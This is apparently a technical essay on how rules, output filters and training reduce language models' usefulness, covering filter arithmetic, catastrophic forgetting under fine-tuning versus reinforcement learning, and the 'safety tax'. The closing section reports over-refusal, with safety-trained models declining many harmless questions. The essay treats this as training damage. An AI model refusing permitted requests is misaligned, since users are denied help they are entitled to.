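A constraint can make a model less useful in three ways. The rule may forbid useful outputs (a rule loss), the filter may reject useful outputs that obey the rule (a filter error), or training may harm abilities unrelated to the rule (training damage). An exact projection can cause only rule losses and filter errors. Training damage arises when a developer trains a network to imitate the projection.

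### The success rate after filtering

Suppose the base model succeeds at a task with probability s, and a share c of its successful outputs pass the filter. Successful outputs that pass have total probability s × c, and dividing by the acceptance rate Z gives the success rate of the filtered model,

s′ = s c / Z.

The success rate rises only if c, the pass rate among successes, exceeds Z, the pass rate over successes and failures together. This happens exactly when successes pass more often than failures do.

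If the original success rate is s = 60%, and the filter passes 95% of successes (c = 0.95) and 90% of all outputs (Z = 0.9), the new success rate is 0.57/0.90, or 63%. The rate rises because the filter rejects 17.5% of failures but only 5% of successes. If the filter instead rejects half of the successes and no failures, then c = 0.5 and Z = 0.7, and the success rate falls to 43%.

A strong constraint, meaning one with a small Z, can therefore be harmless. When Lean checks a proof, the outputs that pass are exactly the successful ones, so c = 1, Z = s and success rises to 100%, however small Z is. But if a filter passes one in 1,000 outputs overall and only one in 2,000 successful outputs, success falls from 60% to 30%. The divergence KL(p‖a) is 6.9 nats for any filter with Z = 0.001, whether success rises or falls.

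The formula doesn't distinguish successes that break the rule from those the filter rejects by mistake, because it counts only what the filter rejects. To separate them, someone has to inspect the rejected successes. In the example where success rises to 63%, the filter rejects 5% of successes. If a fifth of those really break the rule, a filter that correctly accepted the rest would have c = 0.99 and Z = 0.924. The filter's mistakes would then lower success by one percentage point, from 64.3% to 63.3%.

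Better filters and training can't recover useful behaviour that the rule forbids. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) give the example of a medical system that reports the probability that a patient needs urgent care, but may never report a probability above a fixed cap. If the true probability is 80% and the cap is 50%, the best permitted report is 50%, which leaves a gap, KL(true forecast‖report), of 0.193 nats. They prove that such a gap remains even if the system understands the request perfectly and has unlimited data.

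### What an average hides

For a chatbot, the formula applies to each prompt separately, because a filter on answers can't change what users ask. Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary, and for these the base model succeeds 60% of the time and the filter blocks nothing. The other 10% are medical, and the base model answers half of them usefully and refuses the rest. If the filter blocks every medical answer but allows refusals, overall success falls from 59% to 54%. Applying the formula to the pooled outputs would give 56.8%, because it would move probability from medical prompts to ordinary ones.

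The average divergence can also be small despite such losses. Suppose that for one prompt in 1,000, the base model gives a useful answer 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, and the filter rejects all the useful answers. Success on that prompt drops from 99% to zero, and KL(p‖a) is −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Averaged over all prompts, the divergence is 0.0046 nats, the same as if the filter had removed 0.46% of the answers to every prompt. If the base model refused half the time, the average would be even smaller, at 0.0007 nats. Overall success would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which few benchmarks could detect. A developer can find these cases by checking the acceptance rate and the success rate for each topic.

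### RL's Razor

Training damage is easiest to see on tasks that the constraint does not concern. Projecting the answers to each prompt separately leaves the answers to unaffected prompts unchanged. Training a network doesn't guarantee this, because the same weights produce all its answers, so a change made for chemistry questions may alter its answers about cooking. Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting.

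In *RL's Razor* (ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, on picking up a can in a simulator. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated successful examples from other models, such as DeepSeek R1's solutions to the mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

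To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, old abilities stayed almost constant as the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting, most severely in mathematics. On the chemistry questions, the trade-off was much the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

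The best predictor of forgetting was KL(a‖π) averaged over prompts from the new task, which a developer can estimate without knowing which old abilities are at risk. Most of the evidence comes from a network small enough to train hundreds of times. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in KL(a‖π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL(π‖a), 80% for total variation distance, and at most 58% for the size of the change in the weights. For the language models, KL(a‖π) explained 71%.

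This predictor puts the base model first in the KL divergence, whereas the I-projection puts it second. KL(a‖p) is infinite for any hard projection that excludes an output the base model produces, yet projecting separately for each digit image would leave the model's outputs on clothing images unchanged. KL(a‖π) is therefore probably a sign of how much training has disturbed the shared weights, not itself a cause of forgetting.

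The researchers also used the digit task to test the I-projection directly as a training target. In one run, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. A base model that divides its probability equally among the five correct labels already obeys the rule, yet this target is log 5, or 1.61 nats, away from it. In another run, they drew the labels from the I-projection, which is the base model's own distribution with the wrong labels removed. (Their formula for this target reverses the arguments of the divergence, which would make every perfectly accurate target infinitely far away, but their lemma has them in the right order.) Supervised fine-tuning on these labels gave a better trade-off than everything else they tested, including reinforcement learning.

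### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current outputs and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry questions. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that lowered the probability of wrong answers from another model caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own outputs therefore seems to be what limits forgetting.

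Their theory describes reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward as repeated filtering. Each round projects the current policy onto the successful outputs, then fits a new policy to the result using a mass-covering objective. They prove that this process converges to the always-successful policy closest to the starting one under certain conditions, one of which is that the fitting errors over all rounds have a finite sum.

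Small gradient steps can violate this condition. In the four-answer example, with a reward of 1 for every harmless answer, the average reward depends only on the harmful answer's probability. Exact policy-gradient steps on the four logits therefore follow the same path as the negative-likelihood and unlikelihood losses. This path shifts probability towards the first answer and away from the closest distribution. After t steps, the harmful answer's probability is roughly proportional to 1/t, and each fit's error is at least about that large. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the theorem doesn't apply.

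Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not in general have the form their proof requires. Reinforcement learning can miss the closest solution even when it keeps a model closer to its base than imitating another model does. The GRPO-trained model that proved fewer Lean theorems than its base model was also trained without a KL penalty.

### Replications and counterexamples

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning with other models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and tested them on the other tasks as well as on mathematics and safety. Each table entry gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the others, in percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama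 model.

| Trained task | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following. The correlation between KL(a‖π) and forgetting was only 0.52. In simulations with simple bell-shaped distributions, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

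Chen and colleagues also trained on correct answers sampled from the initial model. These are exact samples from the I-projection for each prompt, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. After training on general knowledge, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after imitating the larger model and 0.3 after GRPO. Its KL(a‖π) on the trained task was 39.3, against 4.1 for GRPO, so it had moved far from the distribution that supplied its training data. This is probably because five sampled answers per prompt represent the full distribution poorly, especially at the high learning rate these runs needed to do well on the task. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing.

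These two experiments come closest to comparing a trained model with the exact I-projection. Training on the projection caused the least forgetting when there were ten possible labels, but some of the most when answers were long and samples were few. Evidently, a good target isn't enough to limit forgetting if the training doesn't reach it.

Supervised fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when the teacher is always right. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model in which several tokens express each correct answer, as "4" and "four" do. Supervised fine-tuning learns the teacher's preferred wording along with the answer. Because the weights are shared across prompts, that wording can then outscore the correct answer on an older task. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct wordings equally, and the paper proves that a model which starts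 with no preference among them never acquires one. If the model does start with a preference, the guarantee no longer holds, because the update is larger for the correct wording that is already more likely.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the teacher also affects forgetting. When fine-tuned on examples from Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more than Qwen3-14B-Base, whose own outputs resemble the teacher's. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

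Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a clearer exception to the KL rule in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model retained more of its old abilities than the fine-tuned one, despite a larger KL(a‖π). It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) that had mattered for the task in the base model, compared with 52% after fine-tuning alone. But this was one small model, and they measured KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns KL on the new task.

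*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that how well an old behaviour survives training depends on the target. In its model of an old and a new behaviour, supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone eventually reduces the old behaviour's probability to zero. Mixing in a share λ of old examples keeps that probability at exactly λ. Reinforcement learning hardly disturbs the old behaviour, but its target in this analysis explicitly includes that behaviour, so the comparison with supervised fine-tuning changes the target as well as the method.

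### Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning

Results conflict on whether penalising distance from the base model reduces forgetting, though it should if that distance predicts forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) taught models new facts from documents. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by nearly 15 points in instruction following and more than 25 in mathematics, and adding a KL penalty left the losses about the same. The paper's own method lowered each score by less than five points. It trains the model to predict a sentence without its context, using the original model's predictions with the context as the target.

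*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that combining a small KL penalty with replay (mixing in data similar to the earlier training data) cut forgetting more than sevenfold without slowing learning. With replay and a penalty ten times as strong, forgetting almost disappeared, but the model learned slightly less.

The choice of prompts used to compute the penalty may explain part of the conflict. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to stop narrow training from worsening a model's general behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to keep it well behaved on everything else. Mixing these examples into the training data did not help. Penalising divergence from the original model on the same examples gave one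 of the two best trade-offs, though no method avoided the trade-off. In a second test, examples protected the model mainly on closely related topics, so a penalty may do little to protect abilities that its prompts don't cover.

### Reinforcement learning changes few tokens

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied where in an answer reinforcement learning changes a model. On competition mathematics problems, they compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained to reason by different recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. At each position in the trained models' answers, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models' next-token distributions. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

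The few changes have a large effect on accuracy. When the base model wrote the answers but the SimpleRL model chose the token wherever the two differed strongly, replacing about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matches the trained model. In the other direction, replacing 29 of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered accuracy back to 8%. Reproducing DAPO's larger improvement took about 280 replacements. Even where the two models differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three.

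An exact projection can be sparse in the same way. It changes next-token probabilities only where some continuations are more likely than others to end in a permitted output, and the choice of many tokens in a proof or calculation doesn't affect that likelihood. Sparsity is therefore consistent with reinforcement learning approximating a projection, but it doesn't show that the right tokens change by the right amount. Meng and colleagues also left the least likely tokens out of most of their comparisons, so we can learn little from the results about rare harmful outputs. The results don't measure forgetting either, because they cover only answers to mathematics problems.

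### Editing weights under a capability constraint

*CrispEdit* (ICML 2026) changes particular facts or behaviours in a language model by adjusting its weights, under a constraint that preserves the model's existing abilities. The constraint is measured by a divergence between the old and new models' predictions on reference data. For the usual language-modelling loss, this is a KL divergence with the base model as the first argument. Near the original weights, the divergence grows with the square of the change, quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others. CrispEdit removes the parts of each edit that point in directions where the divergence grows quickly.

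*CrispEdit* projects the change in a model's weights. This is not an I-projection of a distribution, so it doesn't keep the ratios between the probabilities of permitted outputs. The method directly targets the damage done by training, and the paper reports an average loss of general ability below 1%.

That figure does not measure all behaviour near the edited facts. After CrispEdit made 3,000 edits from the CounterFact dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but its score on questions that the edits should not have affected fell from 89.4% to 55.2%. AlphaEdit, another method, scored 69.1% on those questions but made only 94.3% of the edits successfully. On the ZsRE dataset, CrispEdit's score on such questions fell less, from 37.8% to 32.3%.

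### Reasoning loss and over-refusal after safety training

The safety tax is researchers' name for the ability a model loses in safety training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured it for s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model. They fine-tuned the model on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each, all written by other models or people. They also repeated the training with versions of the examples that s1.1-7B had rewritten in its own words. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, after training on the original examples.

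| Training data | Safe responses: original / rewritten | Reasoning accuracy: original / rewritten | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 57.8% | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% / 96.3% | 18.5% / 48.7% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% / 98.1% | 40.7% / 44.1% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% / 98.4% | 21.1% / 42.3% | 81.2% |

The reasoning tests ask mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and a reasonable safety filter would accept nearly every answer to them. Both c and Z would be close to 1, so the formula predicts almost no change. The 39-point drop after training on DirectRefusal is therefore damage from the training. That dataset teaches a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, and the model probably began to reason just as briefly on problems that need long reasoning.

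The over-refusal is also training damage, because the rule permits answers to harmless questions. Its extent depended on the mix of training examples. The model still answered 81% of the harmless questions after training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests, but only 44% after training on ten examples from it, all harmful requests. In a product where a separate classifier blocks answers, the same test would measure the classifier's errors instead of training damage.

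Xie and colleagues found that reasoning loss grew as the model's answers became less similar to the original ones. They measured similarity by shared wording and meaning, not by KL divergence, and the results were noisy. Two of their experiments seem to include the same run, with 600 original examples, but report accuracies of 16.4% and 29.0% for it. Reasoning did not suffer when they trained only a small add-on to the model with the rewritten examples. The model then gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly higher than before this training.

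*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning for safety and removes the part of each step that conflicts with reasoning. For example, if the safety step would change two weights by (3, −1) and the reasoning step would change them by (0, 2), the −1 would partly undo the 2, so the method changes the safety step to (3, 0). The paper reports better safety, fewer needless refusals and no loss of reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters.

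The correction protects reasoning only to a first approximation, for small steps. The method also tends to select reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety step, which keeps that step large but leaves out the problems where it would hurt performance most. Because the model trains on reasoning and safety together, new reasoning gains can hide losses. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the fall below the original model's score, so the tax is zero if the combined training adds one point, even if reasoning training alone would have added five.

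ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' method, comes closest to an I-projection, and models trained with it lost little useful behaviour. But these figures also compare the trained model with the original model, not with the projection.

A developer could make the missing comparison by running the model from before safety training with the safety filter and redrawing any answer that fails. On harmless prompts, this takes little extra computation because Z is close to 1. The change in score from the original model to the filtered one would measure the combined effect of the rule and the filter's errors, and the change from the filtered model to the trained one would measure the damage from training. If s1.1-7B scored 57.5% with the filter, then 39.0 of the 39.3 points lost after DirectRefusal would be due to training.
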